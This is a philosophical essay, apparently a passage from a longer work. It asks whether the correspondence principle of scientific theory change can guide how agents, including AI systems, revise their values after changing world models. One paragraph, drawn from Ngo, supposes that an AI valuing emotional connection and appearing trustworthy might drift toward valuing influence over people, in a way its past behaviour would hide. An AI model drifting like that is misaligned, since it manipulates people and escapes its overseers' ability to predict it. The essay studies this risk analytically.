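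Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, compare the two theories' accounts of the main reactions. (*Calx* was the chemists' word for what remains of a metal after roasting.)

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Roasting a metal in air | The metal releases phlogiston and leaves its calx | The metal gives up electrons to oxygen and forms an oxide |
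| Dissolving a metal in acid | The metal releases phlogiston as inflammable air, and its calx joins the acid to form a salt | The metal gives up electrons to the acid, which releases hydrogen, and a salt forms |
| Turning calx back into metal | The calx takes up phlogiston | The metal's ions take up electrons |

Phlogiston does not exist, but "dephlogistication", its supposed release, corresponds to giving up electrons. Chemists could detect dephlogistication in several kinds of experiment, although they had no reliable way to identify phlogiston itself. Schurz says they were right about the *outer structure* of dephlogistication (its connections with what they observed) but wrong about its *inner structure* (what the process consisted of).

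The two theories contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem would be worthless if its proof used the whole of both. The proof uses only the part of the old theory that connects F with experiments, and that part is consistent with the new theory.

The second premise excludes a good deal, including Aristotle's physics. Aristotle had a separate cause for each kind of motion, so nobody could use one kind to predict another, and Schurz finds no correspondence between his physics and Newton's. The conclusion also holds only within the shared experiments. An old concept may have two counterparts that agree in those experiments but differ elsewhere, as rest mass and relativistic mass do for Newton's concept of mass, an example Schurz (2009) gives in *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth*.

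The theorem can help some agents. Someone who wanted an iron gate to keep its phlogiston now has to stop the iron from giving up electrons, and can still do so by painting the gate. But someone who wanted a jar of phlogiston valued the part that the new theory drops. The theorem gives no counterpart for things that people valued but didn't use to make predictions.

A proof of a similar theorem about values, with choices in place of predictions, would be circular. Premise 3 would require the new utility function to produce the same choices as the old one, which is the correspondence requirement we wanted to justify.

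### Old values as special cases of simpler ones

Agents may also revise their values because they have found a simpler account of them. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes agents that learn to see their old values as special cases of simpler, broader values, and compares this to how Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. The clearest example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Like relativity, utilitarianism also gives clear answers where earlier views gave none.

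Scientists balance simplicity against agreement with the data, while Ngo's agents balance it against *conservatism*, the preservation of their existing values and goals. The old values therefore limit simplification as data do in science, although they are also what the agent is revising.

Utilitarians give simplicity much more weight than conservatism, so they have to accept some conclusions that most people find wrong. For example, if a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save five, a simple count of welfare favours the killing. Utilitarianism contradicts ordinary morality in cases where people were already confident, whereas relativity departs most from Newton's mechanics at speeds nobody had tested.

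Ngo also mentions that many Westerners have reduced most of their moral intuitions to a concern about harm. They are less likely than others to condemn harmless acts, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it. They may think they have corrected a prejudice, but someone who still believes the dead are sacred will see something like a Kuhn loss.

Ngo is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence. An AI system that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematize these into benevolence towards all agents. One that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people instead. In each case, the simpler value would explain the system's earlier behaviour, so that behaviour would be a poor guide to whether the change was safe.

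Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means to welfare, and starts lying whenever it is useful. We can compare this change with Schaffner's account of how a new theory corrects an old one.

| What Schaffner asks of the corrected version | Galileo's law, corrected by Newton's theory | "Never lie", corrected by utilitarianism |
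|---|---|---|
| It follows from the new theory | Acceleration decreases with height | Lie only when it does more good than harm |
| It is more accurate | Instruments can detect the decrease | No instrument can decide between the two rules |
| It shows why the original worked and why it was wrong | The decrease was too small for Galileo to notice | Lies usually do harm, but not always |
| It is strongly analogous to the original | The same quantities, with nearly the same values | Nearly the same advice, but honesty is only a means |

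The utilitarian can explain why the rule against lying worked so well, but this explains an error only if welfare is what matters. A defender of honesty can reply that the utilitarians are the ones in error, because honesty and welfare nearly always go together in everyday life and they mistook one for the other. Both explanations fit all the facts about lies and their effects. A defender of Galileo has no such reply to Newton, because the acceleration of a falling stone decreases with height.

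To show that an old value was mistaken, we need a standard that its holder already accepts. Sometimes there is one, as when the value depended on a false belief or was incompatible with another of the holder's values. Neither criticism assumes that the new value is correct.

A reader of Ngo's post doubted that agents have any reason to systematize. If they value X, Y and Z, and discover a simpler value, W, that would generate all three, the reader saw no reason for them to start caring about W. W may still be a useful shortcut. For example, someone who loves Alice and Bob might judge an economic policy by its effect on the whole economy, giving each state of the economy the average utility of what would probably happen to Alice and Bob in it. This is averaging agreement again, applied to a coarser description of the world instead of a finer one. But the person would still care only about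 Alice and Bob.

Ngo answered that higher-level concepts can reshape the values they subsume. Before Darwin, people had noticed that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory both explained the idea and changed it. Moral rules can be vague too. People may not have decided what counts as a lie, or what to do when two rules conflict. They can keep the rules and accept these gaps, or adopt a simpler value that fills the gaps and changes the rules.

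The reader replied that some values are clear enough to survive any such discovery. If you want a certain gear to turn once a minute, learning what it does in the machine gives you no reason to want something else. Ngo thought even this value could turn out to be vague, because as the gear wears down you may have to decide what counts as the same gear.

Ngo is right that old values often have gaps, and an agent that fills a gap with a simpler value loses nothing. But the person who started lying did more than fill a gap, because the rule "never lie" clearly applied to most of those lies. Its vagueness about other cases is no reason to overrule it where it is clear. The simplicity of the new value is a reason only for someone who already cares about simplicity. Yudkowsky makes fun of the appeal of such simplicity in *Fake Utility Functions*, which begins with people who think they have discovered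 "the One Great Moral Principle" from which all other values supposedly follow.

### When a value rested on a false theory

In Arbital's article on rescuing the utility function, Yudkowsky considers people who loved warmth, accepted the caloric theory, and concluded that caloric made warmth good. Then they learn that caloric doesn't exist. They could stop caring about warmth, or transfer their concern to whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that they instead go back to the liking for warmth they had before adopting the theory, and connect that to the new physics.

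Yudkowsky treats the divine command theory, on which goodness is whatever God wants, in the same way. Believers who conclude that there is no God could despair, obey the nearest thing to a God they can find, or return to the moral feelings they had before the theory and work out what those imply in a world without God. All three responses are consistent, but Yudkowsky expects most undecided people to prefer the third, because the theory depended on a factual mistake and saving it would mean stretching it a long way.

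Schurz's distinction between outer and inner structure makes the caloric case easier. Electricity resembles caloric in inner structure, since scientists once thought of both as fluids. But Schurz matches the amount of caloric in a body with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, which accounts for the same experiments. People who look for the closest thing to caloric in this sense will value the same thing as people who go back to their liking for warmth. Divine commands have no guaranteed counterpart of this kind, because Schurz's second premise excludes explanations that say only that a higher power wanted something to happen. Such explanations don't let anyone predict one event from another.

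It isn't always possible to return to an earlier attitude when a value turns out to rest on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the feeling that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they find out that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier attitude to return to, and they may have to settle for obeying a queen who knows a great deal. Someone whose belief in private property never depended on a factual mistake doesn't need to return to an earlier attitude, and can keep the belief after learning that property is made of atoms.

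A good value with a mistaken origin is a harder case. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology, including the belief that God created all souls equal, seems to have helped turn people against slavery. If people who lose that belief fall back on the feelings they were born with, those feelings may not support equal rights. If they keep believing in equal rights anyway, they need another reason to, because they have rejected the argument that led them there.

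## What could do for values what evidence does for theories

People who give up the theology that led them to believe in equal rights, but keep the belief, need some other support for it. Physicists who change theories can always check the new theory against the observations, and a correspondence requirement on values needs something that can serve the same purpose.

### Where the requirement gets its force in physics

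In 1956, John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim defined reduction entirely in terms of observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an old theory reduces to a new one, relative to a given body of data, on three conditions. The old theory must have some terms that the new one lacks, and the new theory must explain all the data that the old one explained. The new theory must also have more *systematic power*, which means that it predicts more phenomena from fewer data.

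The definition doesn't mention bridge laws or limits. Modern chemistry can therefore reduce the phlogiston theory even though phlogiston doesn't exist, provided that it also recovers the Kuhn loss about metals. Critics find the definition too weak because a new theory that shares only its predictions with the old one doesn't explain why the old one worked, and so gives no reason to keep using it. But the definition isolates the part of the correspondence principle that observations require.

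John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to turn Egan's law into a theorem that any striking pattern in the data must reappear in every good model. He proved a simple version for *maximum entropy* models, which use the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the known averages.

Suppose 80% of the days in a town are warm and 30% are wet. An old model contains only the figure for wet days, so it treats warm and cold as equally likely. A new model contains only the figure for warm days, so it treats wet and dry as equally likely. We can score each model by the average number of bits (binary digits) it takes to record a day's weather in a code based on the model's probabilities. The old model needs 1.88 bits and the new one 1.72, so the new model scores better, even though it is wrong about rain. A model that contains both figures needs 1.60.

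A new model either reproduces what the old one got right or can be improved by adding it. This is because the combined model has all the adjustable numbers of the new model, plus one for each old average. Setting the extra numbers to zero gives back the new model, so the best combined model can't have a worse score. If the scores are the same, the two models are identical, and the new model already implied the old averages.

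The proof assumes that both models describe the same observable quantities, that modellers know the averages exactly, and that there is only one best model of each kind. It is also limited because models that make the same predictions now can draw different conclusions after new evidence. Suppose that half the days are wet instead of 30%. The new model is then right about rain by luck, and adding the old figure changes nothing. If the modellers then learn that only 40% of warm days are wet, the new model still gives a cold day an even chance of rain. The combined model must keep the overall share of wet days at half, so its chance of rain on a cold day rises to 90%.

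The theorem works because we can score every model against the weather, and a model that loses an old success scores worse. We have no such score for utility functions. The theorem does protect an agent's knowledge of how to get what it wants. If a heater used to warm the region faster than a stove did, the temperature agent's new model must reproduce that result. But the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent should go on wanting warmth. In *Science and Human Values*, the philosopher Carl Hempel describes how scientists test hypotheses. They can test the claim that heaters are a good means to warmth, but Hempel thought no test could establish that something is good in itself.

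### Keeping more than the evidence requires

Defenders of the generalized correspondence principle usually want more than agreement with the observations. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, finds three ideas in the principle. *Continuity* means that the series of theories should have no gaps, and *convergence* means that the series should end in a single theory. *Conservatism*, which Shaffer treats as the core, means that a new theory should be the smallest change to the old one that removes its conflict with the data.

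Mercury's orbit shows how conservatism differs from agreement with the evidence. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall found that he could account for the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century in the orbit's precession by letting gravity fall off with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This was a tiny change to Newton's law, whereas Einstein replaced the force of gravity with curved spacetime. Both proposals kept Newton's successes and fitted Mercury's orbit, so conservatism favoured Hall's smaller change. But Hall's exponent turned out not to fit the Moon's motion.

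Shaffer considers two justifications for conservatism. One is the philosopher Michael Friedman's argument that scientists have to assume the correspondence principle, because otherwise nothing would guarantee that successive theories can be compared. Shaffer replies that this argument makes the principle a convention and merely assumes what Kuhn denied.

The other justification comes from the theory of belief revision, which Peter Gärdenfors helped to found. Gärdenfors holds that information is valuable, so we should give up as little of it as possible when we change our minds. This rule doesn't always settle which belief to give up. Suppose the art collector believes that every signed painting is by the artist and that the painting over the fireplace is signed. Then a reliable expert says that someone else painted it. The collector can give up either belief, and neither change is obviously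 smaller. Shaffer notes that logicians have not agreed on an account of minimal change.

Shaffer's main objection is that conservatism can't apply to concepts, since science often advances by replacing them. Defenders of conservatism therefore apply it to equations and constants instead. But an equation without an interpretation doesn't describe the world, so no evidence can have confirmed it, and confirmation was the reason for keeping it.

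This goes too far, because an equation can keep part of its interpretation. Fresnel's equations can still be used to calculate how much light glass reflects, whatever light is. But observations already support that result, so we don't need conservatism to preserve it. The same is true of any other part of an old theory that evidence supports, and the evidence gives us no reason to conserve the rest. Schurz's theorem doesn't change this, since the correspondence it establishes depends on predictions that the two theories share.

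The remaining reasons are practical. Searching among theories similar to one that worked may be the easiest way to find a better one, and physicists save effort by keeping familiar methods. Shaffer sets these reasons aside because they don't show that the resulting theory is more likely to be true.

### Can an observation count against a value?

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagines a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the detective has to correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world fits it.

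If the thermometer shows that the region is cold, an agent that believed it was warm should change its belief, but an agent that wants it to be warm should turn on the heater. The reading gives the second agent no reason to want something else, so the evidential part of the correspondence principle doesn't carry over directly to utility functions.

W. V. O. Quine doubted that observations can count against beliefs about what is good. If he was right, they can't count against values, even if valuing a thing means believing that it is good. In a 1978 essay, reprinted in 1979, he regretted the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. *Quine on Ethics* (Alican 2021) breaks this complaint down into evidence, justification, truth and objectivity, and argues that all four depend on the role of observation. We can observe whether the events predicted by a scientific theory happen.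 We can also observe people performing the acts that a moral code permits or forbids, but we have only our moral standards to judge those acts by. Quine concluded that science still has some claim to correspondence with the world, while ethics has only coherence.

Owen Flanagan objected that acts have observable consequences. If following a rule makes everyone miserable, that seems to be evidence against the rule. Alican answers that we need values to judge which consequences are bad, and we haven't observed those values. The misery counts against the rule for anyone who already objects to misery, as most people do, but it can't help an agent decide whether to keep objecting to misery.

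Gilbert Harman made a related argument in 1977, in *Ethics and observation*. Suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour gasoline on a cat and set it alight. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts this as an observation. It depends on your moral views, but a physicist's observations depend on theory too. A physicist who sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber may think "there goes a proton" just as quickly.

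According to Harman, the two thoughts differ in what we need to explain them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton, which left the trail. To explain yours, we need the children, the burning cat and your moral upbringing. Adding that the act really was wrong doesn't seem to explain anything more. Your reaction is therefore evidence about you, but apparently not about morality. Numbers don't affect our senses either, so Harman considers whether ethics might be more like mathematics. But physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, and never seem to need a moral principle.

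In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams held that if scientists eventually agree, the best explanation may be that things are as they say. He thought people might come to agree about ethics too, but that we couldn't explain their agreement in the same way. Hilary Putnam discusses the argument in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. The problem would arise if, for example, a thousand agents all adopted the same new values after the same change of world model. If one factory built them all, their agreement would be evidence of how they were built rather than of whether the values were right.

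Williams connected this with an *absolute conception* of the world, a description that any competent investigators could reach, however different their senses and interests. It would leave out values, along with the greenness of grass, which depends on eyes like ours. Putnam points out that "supply" and "demand" can't be defined in the language of physics, yet economists discover laws about them. So a subject's absence from physics doesn't prove that it lacks evidence. But economists can check whether prices rise, and Putnam's example doesn't show what an agent choosing between utility functions could check.

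If Quine, Harman and Williams are right, only the conservative part of the principle carries over to values. This fits Ngo's account in *Value systematization*, where an agent's existing values take the place of data. Shaffer's complaint is also less damaging for values than for theories. Physicists want true theories, and keep an old one only as a means to that. An agent that values warmth wants there to be warmth in the future, so it has a reason to keep valuing warmth. But this reason comes from the old values and is no better than they are. If Cowen is right that discounting is a mistake, an impatient agent has the same reason to keep making it.

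### Considered judgments

The most popular candidate for the role of evidence is our moral judgment about particular cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed starting from *considered judgments*, those we make calmly, with confidence and with nothing to gain. We then look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever we are less willing to keep, and we continue until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*.

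Like observations, these judgments have the advantage that we can often state them without using either world model. Someone can go on thinking it was wrong to burn that cat without knowing what cats are made of. The judgments could therefore supply the independent list that a new utilitarian needs to check which parts of the old morality were sound.

But people can reach different equilibria from the same list. In one of Harman's examples, a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and nearly everyone would save the five. This supports the principle that saving more lives is better. Harman then adds the case of the surgeon and the five patients who need organs. Most people keep their judgment that the killing is wrong and restrict the principle, while some utilitarians keep the principle and give up the judgment, and both groups end up with consistent views.

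Physicists sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory, but they can repeat the experiment. Repeating a thought experiment only shows that we still hold the same opinion. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium may do no more than organize our prejudices, since we have no reason to think the judgments it starts from are credible.

Norman Daniels answered in 1979 with *wide* reflective equilibrium, which also includes theories about what people are like and what morality does in a society. Daniels requires some of the judgments behind those theories to differ from the ones the moral principles have to explain, much as Nagel requires the kinetic theory to have evidence apart from the gas law. Daniels also thinks that we trust observations because we can explain why they are reliable, and that philosophers may yet find such an explanation for moral judgments.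 That explanation would be a good answer to Brandt. For now, the extra theories make an equilibrium harder to reach, and so more informative, but the judgments still have only one another for support.

Even reliable judgments might not tell an agent much about new cases. Astronomers can work out a planet's mass from the orbit of one moon and use it to predict the orbits of the others, because these facts are closely connected. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) calls truth *systematic* when it is consistent and cohesive, so that we can infer some truths from others. Queloz argues that truth about values may not be systematic, because there are many values and they can be incompatible or impossible to measure on one scale. For example, Jean-Paul Sartre had a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. We could know exactly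 what he owed to each and still be unable to work out what he should do.

Queloz uses the argument to question how far we can rely on large language models to deliberate for us, since they would have no system with which to fill the gaps in their training data. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that the fault lies in the architecture of AI systems, not in normative subjects. Better architecture would help a system find any connections that exist between moral truths, but it would not create them. The reply therefore leaves open whether an agent, human or artificial, can use its old judgments to settle new cases.

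### Moral facts that explain events

Harman's argument depends on the claim that moral facts explain nothing, which Nicholas Sturgeon denied in *Moral Explanations* (1985). Historians explain some of what Hitler did by his depravity, and the explanation seems good. To test whether a fact helps to explain something, Sturgeon suggests asking whether the thing would still have happened without the fact. For the children's treatment of the cat not to be wrong, it would have had to be different; perhaps they would have been stroking the cat. Then you wouldn't have thought it wrong, so the wrongness does seem to help explain why you thought the actual treatment was wrong.

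Harman can object that we used a moral view to decide what the harmless version would look like. Sturgeon answers that physicists also rely on their theory when they say what would have happened without the proton. Scientists test theories against a background of other theories, and he sees no reason to forbid the same in ethics.

This is hard to fault as a defence of moral explanation, but it doesn't help an agent choose between successors. Suppose one person thinks that burning the cat was wrong because the cat suffered, and another because the children meant to be cruel. Each can truthfully say that they would have reacted differently without the feature they think made the act wrong, so both views pass Sturgeon's test. But they disagree about a child who hurts a cat by accident, and the test doesn't show who is right.

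In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton tried to show how facts about what is good for people could correct their desires. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that clear fluids would help him more than milk. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his actual, ignorant self to drink clear fluids, which is what Railton means by calling them good for him. If he happens to drink some, he will feel better and may start to want them. Railton thinks something similar happens in societies. When a society's rules ignore the interests of a group, members of that group become discontented, and the pressure to change the rules grows.

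Philip Kitcher also treats progress as solving problems. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he suggests that our ancestors first made moral rules to prevent the conflicts that arose when they ignored one another's wishes. A change in the rules is progress if it deals with such problems better, and we can recognize this without knowing where ethics will end up, just as we can recognize an improvement in a tool. *Moral Progress* (2021) adds a method in which everyone affected discusses the problem with the best information available and looks for a solution they can all live with.

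We can at least observe discontent, and it doesn't depend on anyone's theory of matter. It comes closer than anything else here to the independent course of nature that Quine found missing in ethics. But it is an unreliable signal. A government can reduce conflict by silencing those who complain, and animals and future generations can't complain at all. We need a value that doesn't come from observing discontent to decide that silence isn't a solution.

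Railton's account also has trouble when the agent's whole world model changes. Lonnie's informed self has the same basic desires but knows more facts about fluids. If fluids as Lonnie conceived them turn out not to exist, his informed self has to know what to want in the new terms before it can advise him. Boyd's naturalism has a similar gap, since even a reliable way of discovering what goodness consists of wouldn't make an agent care about it.

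### Pleasure, pain and past choices

Feelings survive a change of theory better than almost anything else we value. A toothache, for example, hurts just as much if pain turns out to be a state of the brain. Some philosophers have treated feelings as evidence, and Morton White proposed that they do for ethics what sense experience does for science. Alican objects that Quine wanted observations on which any witnesses would agree, and one person can't feel another's toothache.

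That objection doesn't matter for an agent that only has to settle its own values. But feelings may not settle even how bad a pain is. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held a hand in the water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more, while it warmed by about one degree. More than two thirds chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more. To use pain as data, we first have to decide whether to count the pain of each moment or the memory of the whole experience.

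Feelings also leave most of the problem untouched, since many values, like the temperature agent's, don't concern feelings at all.

An agent can instead consult the record of its own choices. Economists often infer preferences this way, and the record stays the same whatever the agent now believes about physics. But the collector's record fits a lover of genuine paintings, a lover of forgeries and someone who is indifferent. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown more generally that any behaviour fits two agents equally well: one that pursues some goal perfectly, and one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst means to it. We need assumptions about how rational an agent is before we can infer what it wants from its choices.

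If we make those assumptions and find out exactly what the agent valued, we have learned a fact about the past. The agent can't work out what to want next from that fact alone, just as a physicist can't learn about light only from knowing what Newton believed about it. The agent also needs the rule that it should keep wanting the same thing, which is conservatism again.

### A concept can carry over without its weight

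An agent that accepts this rule still has to find its old concepts in the new world model, and evidence can help. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them differently. A *latent* is an unobserved variable in such an explanation. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could calculate the value of her latent from his, even though she doesn't know what his is.

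Alice can be sure if her latent meets two conditions. First, it must account for the whole connection between the two observables, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about one from the other. Bob's latent must do this too. Second, Alice must be able to work out the value of her latent from either observable alone. Her latent then contains only information that appears in both observables, and Bob's latent must contain all such information because it accounts for the whole connection between them.

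Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate a gas's temperature very precisely from any reasonably large part of it, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part from those in a distant part. Anyone who can explain why the parts are correlated can therefore calculate the temperature, whatever concepts they use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob might use one of the observables as his latent, so he must be able to calculate Alice's latent from that observable alone.

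The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the two results will nearly always agree. Bob thinks instead about the coin's bias, the chance of heads on each flip. If every bias was equally likely at first, Carol's result carries one bit of information, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits of that information.

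The theorem helps the temperature agent. De Blanc's program looked for a translation that made predictions match, and the theorem shows when such a translation must exist. But it doesn't guarantee, for example, that "genuine" will have a counterpart in the next model, because if a forger is good enough, nobody can tell from a painting who made it.

Where the theorem does apply, it translates the concept but doesn't determine what value to place on it. People who have bet on heads and people who have bet on tails can use the same translation between Carol's concept and Bob's. Likewise, exact counterparts for the warmth of a room and the heat of chili peppers wouldn't determine how to weigh one against the other.

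### The old utility function as judge

The agent could try to settle the remaining questions by checking which successor its old utility function would rank highest. This seems the obvious test because the agent wants to preserve its old values.

The old collector's utility function can't play the role that evidence plays for theories. All three successors described earlier buy unexamined paintings, as the old collector did, so the old function rates them equally. It could distinguish them only if it assigned a value to owning a forgery, and that is the value we are trying to find.

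Suppose the collector fills in the missing value first and then applies the test. The first successor values a genuine painting and a forgery at 10 each, the second at 13 and 3, and the third at 4 and 24. All three value the sculpture at 8. Each can inspect a painting that has a 70% chance of being genuine, and then take either the painting or the sculpture. The first always takes the painting, the second takes it only if it is genuine, and the third only if it is forged. The table gives the expected utility of each way of choosing by each successor's standards.

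| By the standards of the successor who | Always take the painting | Take only genuine paintings | Take only forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to forgery | 10 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Prefers genuine paintings | 10 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Prefers forgeries | 10 | 5.2 | 12.8 |

Every successor rates its own way of choosing highest, so whichever translation the collector used will pass the test. The test can detect a mistake in carrying out a translation, such as buying forgeries after deciding that they are worth 3, but not a mistake in choosing the translation.

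A collector who is unsure could give each successor a probability and average their utilities. This is possible here because all three agree about the two outcomes that fix the scale. If the three are equally likely, always taking the painting is best, with an average utility of 10. If the collector rules out the lover of forgeries and divides the probability equally between the other two, taking only genuine paintings is better, with an average of 10.45. The choice now depends on the probabilities, which the collector can base on evidence about its own past dispositions, as Mahtani's account suggests, but only if the right successor is the one that those dispositions favoured.
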